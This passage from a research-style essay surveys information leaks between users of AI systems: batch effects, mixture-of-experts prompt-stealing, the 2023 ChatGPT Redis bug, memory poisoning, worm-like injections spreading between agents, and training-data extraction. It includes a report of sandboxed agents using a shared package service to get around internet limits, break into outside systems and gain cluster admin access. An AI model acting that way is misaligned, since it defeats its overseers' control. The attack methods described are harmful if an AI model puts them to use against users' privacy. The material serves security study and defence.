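Batch size can change an answer because the GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different sizes. With only a few requests, a kernel may split one long sum among several parts of the chip to keep them busy, then add the partial results. With many requests, it can give each part whole sums to do. The two methods round at different points, so their results differ slightly. That difference can decide the next token when two candidates have almost the same score, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

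The lab asked an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the lab used its own batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Morph sells models for editing code, where varying answers are more of a nuisance than in chat.

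This effect leaks little information. It depends on how many tokens the other customers have in the batch, not on what they wrote, so it reveals at most how busy the server is, which response times reveal more clearly. The effect matters more for testing, since someone who checks a model on a quiet server may not see the answers that customers get on a busy one. It also violates an assumption behind Sun and Xiao's design for a leak-free cache.

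### Experts with limited room

In a mixture-of-experts model, the text of the other requests in a batch can affect a request's output, as well as the number of those requests. The model replaces part of each layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them, so the model can have many weights without using them all for every token.

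An expert that receives too many tokens can hold up the whole batch. To prevent this, some designs give each expert a buffer that holds a fixed number of tokens. When the buffer is full, the server sends further tokens to a less suitable expert or drops them, so they skip that expert's processing.

Hayes and colleagues' *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) illustrates the danger with two requests of two tokens each and two experts whose buffers each hold two tokens. The server assigns tokens to experts in batch order. If the router ranks the first expert highest for all four tokens, the first request fills that expert's buffer and leaves no room for the second. The second customer may then get a worse answer than before, despite sending the same text.

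An attacker can do this on purpose by searching for text whose tokens fill the buffers of the experts that other people's requests need. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this as a proof of concept, on a server that dropped any token that didn't fit. In the terms of the 1975 tutorial, the attacker modifies another user's results without authority, and the only shared state used is how full a buffer is.

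If an attacker can push a victim's token out of a buffer, a victim's token can also push out the attacker's, and the attacker can see the effect in their own reply. Yona and colleagues used this to recover prompts in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024). Their target used expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the entire batch until its buffer is full. The attack goes roughly as follows:

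1. The attacker already knows the beginning of the victim's prompt and guesses the next token. They send a message made of that beginning and the guess.
2. In the same batch, they send "blocking" text, chosen in advance because a particular expert scores it highly. It fills the expert's buffer until one place is left. They also send a long stretch of padding, because the buffers grow with the size of the batch and the attacker needs to control how much room there is.
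3. If the guess is right, the attacker's token and the victim's token follow identical text and have identical scores, so they tie for the last place. The software breaks ties in a predictable way, and the attacker can recognize the tie from its effect on their own output.
4. The attacker adds the confirmed token to the known beginning and guesses the next one.

If a model has more than one layer of experts, a token that loses its place in the first layer enters the second with different values. The attacker then has to work out which experts the victim's token passes through before they can interpret the result of a guess.

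The attack needed about 100 queries per token on a two-layer version of Mixtral, an open-weight model whose released version has 32 layers. At that rate, a 500-token prompt would take about 50,000 queries. Each query works only if the victim's prompt is in the same batch, so the victim would have to send that prompt about 50,000 times, which few customers do.

Both attacks need strangers to share a batch, which is normal in commercial services. Their other conditions, expert-choice routing and dropped tokens, are less common. Expert-choice routing suits text generation badly because each expert picks from all the tokens at once, including later ones that the model hasn't generated yet. Mixtral's router instead picks two of eight experts for each token, so Yona and colleagues had to alter it. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, its V3 model drops no tokens when it answers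 requests. Both attacks would therefore probably fail against the best-known open models as their developers run them. Companies with closed models rarely publish how their routers handle a full buffer, so outsiders can't rule out the attacks on those models.

### ChatGPT in March 2023

After the model processes a batch, the server has to return each answer to the customer who asked for it. An error here can give one customer another customer's data in readable form, without an attack or any need to guess the contents.

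OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes the best-documented case, which did not involve the language model. ChatGPT kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. The open-source library redis-py managed a shared pool of connections between ChatGPT's servers and Redis. A server took a connection from the pool, sent a query, read the result and returned the connection.

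The bug appeared when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the response. The connection went back into the pool with the response unread, and the next request to use that connection received it. Usually the response was the wrong type of data and caused an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the server accepted another user's data as valid.

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a surge of cancelled requests. A bug then let some users see the titles of another user's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and later found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card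 numbers, but not full card numbers.

The 1.2% figure covers people whose details could have been visible. OpenAI believed the number whose data reached someone else was extremely low, because another subscriber had to open a misdirected confirmation email or look at a particular account page during those hours.

This is much like the 1966 accident in which CTSS displayed its password list. In both cases the code worked well enough until conditions changed, and then one user's leftover data appeared where another user's data belonged.

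### Claude in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, customers of Anthropic reported something that sounded similar, but the evidence is much thinner.

Anthropic's status updates, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026), confirmed a service failure in which success rates fell and then recovered. According to the company's incident report, as summarized in VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026), the failure began at 15:08 UTC and affected Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, all of which had recovered by 18:27. Anthropic did not say in the report that any customer's data had been exposed.

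cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes user reports of replies unrelated to their prompts, including a widely shared case in which one person's task appeared in a stranger's response. cside has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that monitors what runs in web browsers, but it stated that Anthropic had not confirmed the reports.

The reports fit the pattern of 2023, when a single bug caused many errors and, in a few cases, sent data to the wrong person. But servers produce errors for many reasons, and most such incidents don't send anyone's data to the wrong person.

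A reply that seems to contain another customer's data is also poor evidence of a leak by itself, because language models can invent convincing data. In May 2025 a user reported to OpenAI that a model had revealed someone else's data, and published a warning in July. After OpenAI replied, the user corrected the story in requilence (2025). A fault had cut many seconds of speech down to an empty input without an error message, and the model had made up an answer. Most of the financial figures in the answer were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000, and they didn't match any real company's accounts.

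A report would be much stronger if the supposed owner recognized the text, or if the provider's logs showed the same answer going to two accounts. The owner may have recognized the text in the case of the misplaced task, but cside does not describe how anyone established whose task it was. A delivery error on June 5 seems plausible but has not been proven.

Companies that build on these models can misdeliver data too. On May 1, 2025, Asana, which makes software for managing work, launched a feature that let AI systems query its customers' data. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* (2025) describes a flaw in the feature that exposed customers' data to other customer organizations for over a month, until its discovery on June 4. Asana itself reported the exposure.

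### Separate the state or fix the code

The remedy for each of these failures depends on whether it would still happen if all the code worked as its authors intended.

The attacks on expert buffers would work even in software without bugs, because a full buffer is supposed to reject tokens and the router has no information about which customer a token belongs to. The provider therefore has to isolate the state, either by making the buffers big enough for every token that could arrive or by giving each request its own allowance. Both waste some capacity when demand is uneven. Rounding differences don't require a bug either, since each kernel does its sums correctly by its own method. Batch-invariant kernels remove the influence of other requests in the batch, but a provider could reasonably reserve them for customers who need repeatable answers and will pay for the lost speed.

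The ChatGPT leak would not have happened if redis-py had worked as intended, so the main remedy was to fix the library. It managed shared state, but it was also a common design, so one patch fixed it for everyone who installed the new version. Isolating users in separate connection pools would have contained the damage, because a leftover answer could only have gone back to its owner, but ChatGPT had far too many users for that to be practical.

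OpenAI chose a cheaper safeguard, adding checks that the data returned from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check is one more mechanism that everybody depends on, but it is small enough to examine thoroughly, and it can catch mistakes in the much larger body of code behind it, including undiscovered ones. It needs a reliable record of who owns each piece of data, though, and it would not prevent another customer's input from crowding a token out of a buffer, because the damaged answer still goes to the right person.

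## Memory and context shared between agents and users

An ownership check like the one OpenAI added does little for a team that shares one AI agent, because the agent is supposed to use what it learned from one person to help another.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database, a browser or an email account, which it can use over many steps. Its context is all the text the model processes at once: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the steps so far and the tools' output. The context has a limited length, and each new session starts without the text of earlier ones. Long-term memory is stored outside the model and carries information from one session to the next.

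### How an entry reaches a later prompt

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes a common memory design in which each entry pairs a past request with the agent's solution. When a new request arrives, the agent's software finds the few entries with the most similar requests and places them before the new request in the prompt as worked examples. The model then writes a solution, and if it works, the software may store it with the request as a new entry. Other designs store short facts, summaries or linked notes, but they also add text to the prompt.

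A model can't reliably distinguish information from instructions in the text in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) traces this to models processing trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens. A conventional processor can block code from running in memory marked as data. Developers have tried marking untrusted text and training models not to obey it, but persistent attackers keep getting past the markings.

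An agent with memory can keep acting on a false claim in later tasks. Suppose an email falsely claims that the user wants all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later one. A shared prompt cache can reveal that someone sent a particular text, but a shared memory passes on the text itself and can change what the agent does for the next user.

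### One user's definition in another user's answer

This can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, follow one entry through an agent that answers questions about hospital records:

1. User A asks how many patients there were last year. The agent takes this to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0.
2. User B asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange.
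3. User C asks the question in A's words. The software retrieves B's entry because it is so similar, the model adopts B's definition, and C gets the wrong answer, 2.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, such as a rounding rule or a way of counting patients. They paired each with up to three later tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could otherwise do correctly. The stored convention spoiled 60% and 71% of the later runs on two hospital databases, and 57% in a simulated Slack workspace. These figures show that the agent seldom recognized a rule as one person's preference. They don't measure how often an ordinary office would have this problem, because the researchers chose later tasks that were related to the conventions.

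Many of the errors would be hard to notice. On one hospital database, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers. On the other, which has a more complicated structure, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user would at least know something had gone wrong.

### Extracting other people's records

A curious or hostile user can also ask an agent for the contents of its shared memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* tested this on a hospital agent and a shopping agent, each with 200 stored requests. The attacker had an ordinary account and knew only roughly what each agent did. The attacker's prompts asked the agent to output the examples it had retrieved from memory, in a form that suited its normal output. With 30 such prompts, the attacker obtained 50 of the stored requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

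The agents revealed nearly every entry that reached the prompt. Each attack could expose only the three or four entries that the software retrieved for it, and many attacks retrieved the same ones, so the 30 attacks brought up just 55 different entries in the hospital agent and 27 in the shopping agent. Attackers can retrieve a wider range of entries if they know how the software measures similarity. In a test with 50 attacks on the shopping agent, this knowledge raised the number of different entries retrieved from 35 to 84, although the agent then revealed a smaller share of them.

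All the users in these tests shared one store. Giving each user a separate store prevents one user's requests from retrieving another's entries, but *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that data can still leak through the tools an agent calls. An agent that books a medical appointment may include remembered health details in the request it sends to the booking service. A malicious tool can exploit this by returning text that persuades the agent to look up and send more. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, such a tool extracted 80% of a user's records when it had unlimited opportunities, and 47% when the user triggered it only 20 times. If many people's agents call the same tool, its developer can collect data from all of them, so the tool becomes the common mechanism.

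The data exposure at Asana in 2025 came from a connector, a service that lets AI products access a company's data. According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), users at other organizations might have seen data including task details, project information, comments and uploaded files, within the limits of each user's permissions.

Security Boulevard (2025) reported Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, and advised those customers to search their AI-generated summaries for other organizations' data and delete it. Repairing the connector doesn't remove misdirected records that an agent may already have copied into a summary or a memory, a difficulty that the ChatGPT leak did not have.

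### Planting a false record

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can corrupt a shared memory just by asking questions. The attack is called MINJA, and one version is meant to make a hospital agent look up patient B whenever somebody asks about patient A. The attacker sends requests about A that include a false reason for consulting B's records, then repeats them with less and less of the false reason. The agent imitates its own stored answers and fills in what is missing. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions about A, each paired with a solution that uses B's data.

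Averaged over several agents and tasks, the attacker planted the intended entry in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the false reasoning. Results ranged from 57% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 99% for redirecting purchases by a shopping agent.

Honest entries can crowd out false ones, but not reliably. As the number of honest requests rose from 25 to 100, MINJA's success at swapping patients fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on the other and in the shop. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested the same kind of attack on agents that started with six genuine entries in memory. The attack succeeded in 6% to 38% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 0% to 27% with a small Llama model, depending on how many entries the agent retrieved.

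*MemoryDojo* gives a more recent and detailed picture. Its attacker has no account and places one hostile instruction in something the agent reads, such as a document. The researchers then followed the instruction through five open-source memory systems, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, while the agent carried out ordinary tasks:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried it out | The same, with wording tuned to the system | Mixed tasks after a long honest history |
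|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the instruction, so the differences between them arose mostly after storage. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but retrieves only short facts about how things are related, and these often left the instruction out. The last column comes from agents that had already stored about 50 ordinary conversations, which competed with the instruction for retrieval. Their rates per task were low but add up over a long run. With Memora, 45% of runs included at least one task in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

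These experiments gave each agent a single user. A team's memory would probably hold more legitimate entries to dilute the attack, but it would also expose the agent to every document that any member asks it to read.

Commercial assistants can store planted memories too. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that an attack put the intended false memory into both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 attempts. In its wider tests, the complete attack changed the model's answers in 41% to 74% of cases when the later request was related to the false memory, but in at most 1% when it was not. A test that plants an instruction and looks for harm in the same conversation would miss this delayed effect. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents that did well on such tests were still vulnerable when the harm came later.

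### Spread from one agent to another

When agents read text written by other agents, an instruction can include an order to pass it on. Morris II, an experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, used email assistants that stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. A hostile message could make an assistant copy it into an outgoing email along with private information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results, which came from 2,000 messages belonging to 20 Enron employees. In one set-up, about one in five emails written by a compromised assistant compromised another assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the attack kept working nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

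A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Agent Smith, an early experiment in which a jailbreak spread through up to a million simulated agents that chatted in random pairs.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models under conditions that should make spreading harder. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants could not contact each other. They only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. The researchers put a hostile instruction in one document and tracked it through groups of 3 to 12 assistants:

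| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs in which the chain reached a fourth assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

With 30 assistants and three hostile documents at the start, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. Their memories were private, but the instruction still spread through the documents they shared. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end the spread, since the assistant could pick up the instruction again from the next document. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it.

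The main version of the attack, however, relied on a server run by the attacker. Assistants sent their new documents to the server, which inserted a clean copy of the instruction. Without it, the wording degraded each time an assistant stored or rewrote it. A firm could therefore block this version by limiting which servers its agents can contact. The researchers also tuned the wording separately for each model, which took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant.

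*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of ideas spreading between agents as real but currently limited. In the main experiment, one agent in a team of six programming agents tried to convert the others to an idea by sending them messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the idea that AI should dominate humans, while DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted it. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

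The two studies are compatible, because persuading an agent to hold a belief is different from getting it to follow an unnoticed instruction about handling files. The effort behind the attack also matters, since an attacker who expected a warning could presumably search for wording that overcomes it. Laboratory tests may also overstate the danger, because they leave out most everyday traffic. *AgentWorm* (2026), which tested a similar attack through agents' messages, notes that in real channels a hostile message competes for the model's attention with a constant flow of other messages.

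Text of this kind already exists outside such experiments. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models to resist attacks. The instructions had no effect outside simulated tools. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts containing hostile instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, within 72 hours.

### What the remedies cost

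Giving each user a separate memory prevents both accidental contamination and direct extraction between users. In an experiment described in the survey of memory security, any one of three measures stopped an agent from returning another user's entries: dividing the store, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, or checking the owner afterwards. However, separate memories also prevent the agent from reusing one colleague's solution to help another. Dong and colleagues say developers share memories because agents need many worked examples from varied uses. As with cache keys, a firm can compromise by giving each project its own memory.

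A looser arrangement keeps one store and labels each entry with its owner, but it relies on the model to follow the labels, which it may not do. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested this arrangement with models from several companies. The prompt named the owner of every preference and told the model that the current user's preferences came first. Models still sometimes applied the wrong person's preferences, such as a colleague's naming rule in code or another customer's preference for business-class flights.

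Information-flow control enforces the labels outside the model. Software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any output that the labels don't permit. But a model mixes everything in its context, so the software has to treat each answer as depending on all of it. If an engineering firm's agent reads files from three confidential projects, only people cleared for all three may see the answer, even if it used just one file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that after enough mixing, every label covers everything and the labels become useless. The firm can authorize exceptions, but someone has to decide which are safe.

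*Always-On Agents* (2026) suggests a simpler rule for shared memory: storing an entry must never silently widen the group of people it applies to. Under that rule, user B's definition of "last year" would have applied only to B unless somebody chose to make it the hospital's standard.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad entry can do harm, but they also make the agent forget useful things, so users have to repeat themselves. They do little against an attacker who plants an entry just before the victim's request. Deleting a bad entry may not be enough, because the agent may have copied its instruction into other entries. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests of A-MEM with tuned wording, the agent retrieved the planted instruction from an entry written or altered after the original one in 63% of the later tasks where it retrieved the instruction at all.

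Reviewing entries before storing them works best on plain conversation. Yang, Li and colleagues had a model remove personal conventions from each entry, or store nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful content. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the hospital databases. The database entries included program code, and a convention that the model removed from the text could remain in the code.

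A reviewer also rejects some harmless entries. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag risky requests to a hospital agent. It caught 123 of 135 attacks but flagged 34 of 50 legitimate requests, an error rate few hospitals would accept.

Some protection is much simpler. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studied agents that lead users to reveal more by using personal details they remember. Memory made the agents more helpful but increased this leakage. Instructing the agents to hold back in their replies reduced the leakage to about the level of an agent with no memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. The study covered conversations with one user at a time, so it did not test for contamination between users.

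### The 1975 principles in papers about agents

Recent papers have begun to apply the 1975 tutorial to agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes three principles from it: least privilege (give each component only the permissions its task requires), complete mediation (check every access every time) and psychological acceptability (make protection easy to use). It adds a fourth, defence in depth (use several layers of protection). The paper's design, AgentSandbox, also partly follows least common mechanism, though that is not one of the four principles behind it. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile, while a temporary agent handles each task with only the data it needs and disappears afterwards. A hostile instruction that reaches one temporary agent therefore can't easily affect the next task.

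*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists five principles: least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, protecting the trusted parts of a system from tampering, and allowing for human error. Least common mechanism is missing here too, although one of the paper's cases illustrates it well. In 2026 OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes for internal training and tests, with some safeguards switched off. The sandboxes shared a service for fetching software packages. Agents used it to communicate between runs and to get around limits on internet access. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

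The paper cites failures of complete mediation, information flow and least privilege as causes, and all three did fail. But a designer following least common mechanism would first have asked whether the runs needed a shared service that all of them could write to.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that separate attempts at one programming test could overwrite files in a common workspace, and that a set of browser tests shared applications and user accounts. A retail test avoided such sharing by loading fresh data for every trial.

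OpenAI could have given each run its own read-only copy of the packages, which would have closed that channel between runs and removed the need for a service with internet access. But the copies would have needed more storage and upkeep, as private copies usually do, and the agents could have used only packages chosen in advance.

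## Training data that one contributor can recover from a shared model

Somebody can label, divide or delete the entries in an agent's memory. A model's weights also carry information from one person to another, but training mixes all the text into the same numbers, so nobody can simply remove one contributor's part.

A model's weights are a common design for the products built on it. They are also shared state for the people and firms whose text trained it, many of whom don't know that they share anything. Each text changes the weights slightly during training, and anyone who can query the finished model may be able to detect the change.

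Suppose a software supplier trains one model on documents from two engineering firms and lets both use it. Whether one firm can learn the other's prices depends on what the model has memorized and how much of that a user can extract.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a text if its weights hold enough information to give that text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text in its output. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) stress that all extracted text must be in the weights, which can also hold text that nobody manages to extract.

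Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a text and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. It can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients in a cancer trial, learning that a person's record was in the training data would reveal that person's diagnosis.

The standard test for extraction takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A finer version multiplies the model's probabilities for those 50 tokens to find how often it would produce all of them. A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. Ordinary text scores far lower, because most sentences could continue in several ways at many points.

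### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and colleagues ran an early attack of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had the model generate text, picked out passages that looked memorized, and checked which ones came from the training data.

Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages of training data. The longest was more than 4,000 characters, and one was the entire abstract of a paper in a Nature journal. ChatGPT's training as a chatbot normally keeps memorized text from appearing, but the attack bypassed that training and made such text appear 150 times as often, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that summarizes the work. The attackers couldn't choose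 which passages came out, so this would have been a poor way to look for a particular rival's tender.

### Whole books from newer models

Targeted extraction has since become much more effective, at least for famous books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They ran the 50-token test at closely spaced points throughout each book.

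Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from the whole collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given a few opening words, it generated almost the entire 304-page Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most models had memorized little of most books. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, could be extracted from any model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but an individual contributor can learn very little from such an average.

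Commercial services add refusals and filters that are meant to stop this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four such services in August and September 2025. These were their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
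| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, so coincidence can't explain the figures. As a control, they tried the attack on a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and it failed. The attack recovered 10% or less of most of the other books. All four models are now more than a year old, and the results don't show how well current models resist the attack.

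### What makes a text extractable

How often a text is repeated greatly affects whether it can be recovered from a model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain lines that are widely quoted online. Another model, Phi 4, reproduced parts of a book it was not trained on, but only where the book quoted well-known sources such as the Bible. A contributor can't control this risk alone, because it also depends on how often other people copy the text.

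Larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B memorized far more than the 8B version, although Meta had trained both on the same books. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Some individual books were exceptions. At one threshold, for example, slightly more of *Sandman Slim* could be extracted from a model with 12 billion parameters than from Llama 3.1 70B.

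Attackers can also extract more text if they supply a longer opening. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with openings of 800. But an attacker who needs 800 tokens to get the next 50 must already have most of the text. This kind of extraction looks most dangerous for documents with a long, widely known opening and a short private part, such as a standard form that somebody has filled in.

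In most products, other text comes before what the user types, such as instructions or documents the software has looked up. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text protects the training data, using 50,000 web passages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Adding a document to the prompt made many borderline passages too improbable to count as extractable, but made a few others extractable for the first time. It hardly affected the strongly memorized passages. The added document mattered less when the prompt contained a longer opening from the passage.

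### How long a match has to be

Some claims about extraction are stronger than their evidence supports. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models fine-tuned on some books reproduced up to 85–90% of other books. If that is right, anyone who can pay to fine-tune a commercial model could recover much of what other people contributed to it.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts any run of five matching words, whereas the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts included detailed summaries about half as long as the passages, which could give away some of the wording. The researchers also pooled 100 attempts at every passage, so they searched for matches in about 100 times as much text as the book contains. But Cooper accepts that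 the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

Cooper helped write most of the extraction studies described here and devised competing measures, so is not a neutral judge. Still, the objection seems sound. Fine-tuning raised the coverage of *Gone Girl* from 6% to about 35%, which is hard to attribute to the prompts alone. But a model that has learned to imitate novelists will also produce more of their stock phrases by chance. Only a test on books that the models had never seen could separate these chance matches from memorized text.

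Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran that sort of control on Wikipedia. They compared 5,000 passages from the training data of a model named OLMo 2 with 5,000 passages from articles written after its training data ended:

| Length the model had to complete | Passages from the training data | Newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
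| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With 10 tokens, the model completed the newer passages, which it can't have memorized, about a quarter as often as the old ones. With 50 tokens, such false positives almost disappear.

The same study distinguishes what a model has memorized from what an attacker could realistically extract. The researchers compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the older one. An attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the other memorized text is so improbable that, at a thousand attempts a second, the model would take several times the age of the universe to produce it. The 12.3% figure matters more to a firm worried about leaks, although a better attack could raise it.

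### Finding out whether a text was used

Membership inference has turned out to be surprisingly hard on large language models, even though it sounds easier than extraction because the attacker wants only a yes or a no.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests the likelihood ratio attack, one of the strongest known methods for inferring whether a model was trained on a particular text. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, then checks which group the target model more closely resembles in how well it predicts the text. The researchers trained over 4,000 models for these tests, each with between 10 million and a billion parameters.

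The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than a text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 128 reference models and ordinary training, in which the model sees each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For a typical attack, that means an advantage of at most about 0.4, compared with 0.98 for the best attacks on shared prompt caches. Repetition again made the attack more successful, raising the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 when a model went through its training data ten times.

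Very few attackers could afford to train even one copy of a leading commercial model, let alone 128. Methods that need no reference models are cheaper but often do little better than guessing. The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for today's commercial models, which are far larger than any model tested.

Membership inference and extraction expose different texts. Of the 1,000 texts that a membership inference attack flagged most confidently in one model, 713 were in the training data. Extracting even the easiest of those with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A developer who shows that a model resists one of these attacks has therefore shown little about whether it resists the other.

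### One contributor's data can expose another's

In all these attacks, the attacker only queries the model. A contributor can also add to the training data, and Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that this can make someone else's secret easier to recover.

Researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 on about three million tokens of Wikipedia text, to which they added a 125-token passage followed by a secret six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage but not the number, and ranked all million possibilities by how likely each was according to the trained model. In a typical case, the right number ranked 9,018th. In a second test, the attacker could also choose an unusual passage to go before the secret and add 64 copies of it to the training data, each followed by zeros instead of the number. The attacker then found half the secrets within 230 guesses. The added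 text made up 0.3% of the training data.

Training on the zeros makes the model predict zeros after the passage, so every real number becomes very improbable. The one genuine example then greatly changes the right number's score relative to the others. Adding copies of a guessed number would not help, because the model would learn the guess whether or not it was correct.

The principle is easier to see in a simpler model, a classifier that labels an item by majority vote among the most similar training examples. An attacker can plant examples that make the vote so close that the victim's record, if present, decides the result. The attacker can then tell from the label alone whether the record is in the training data.

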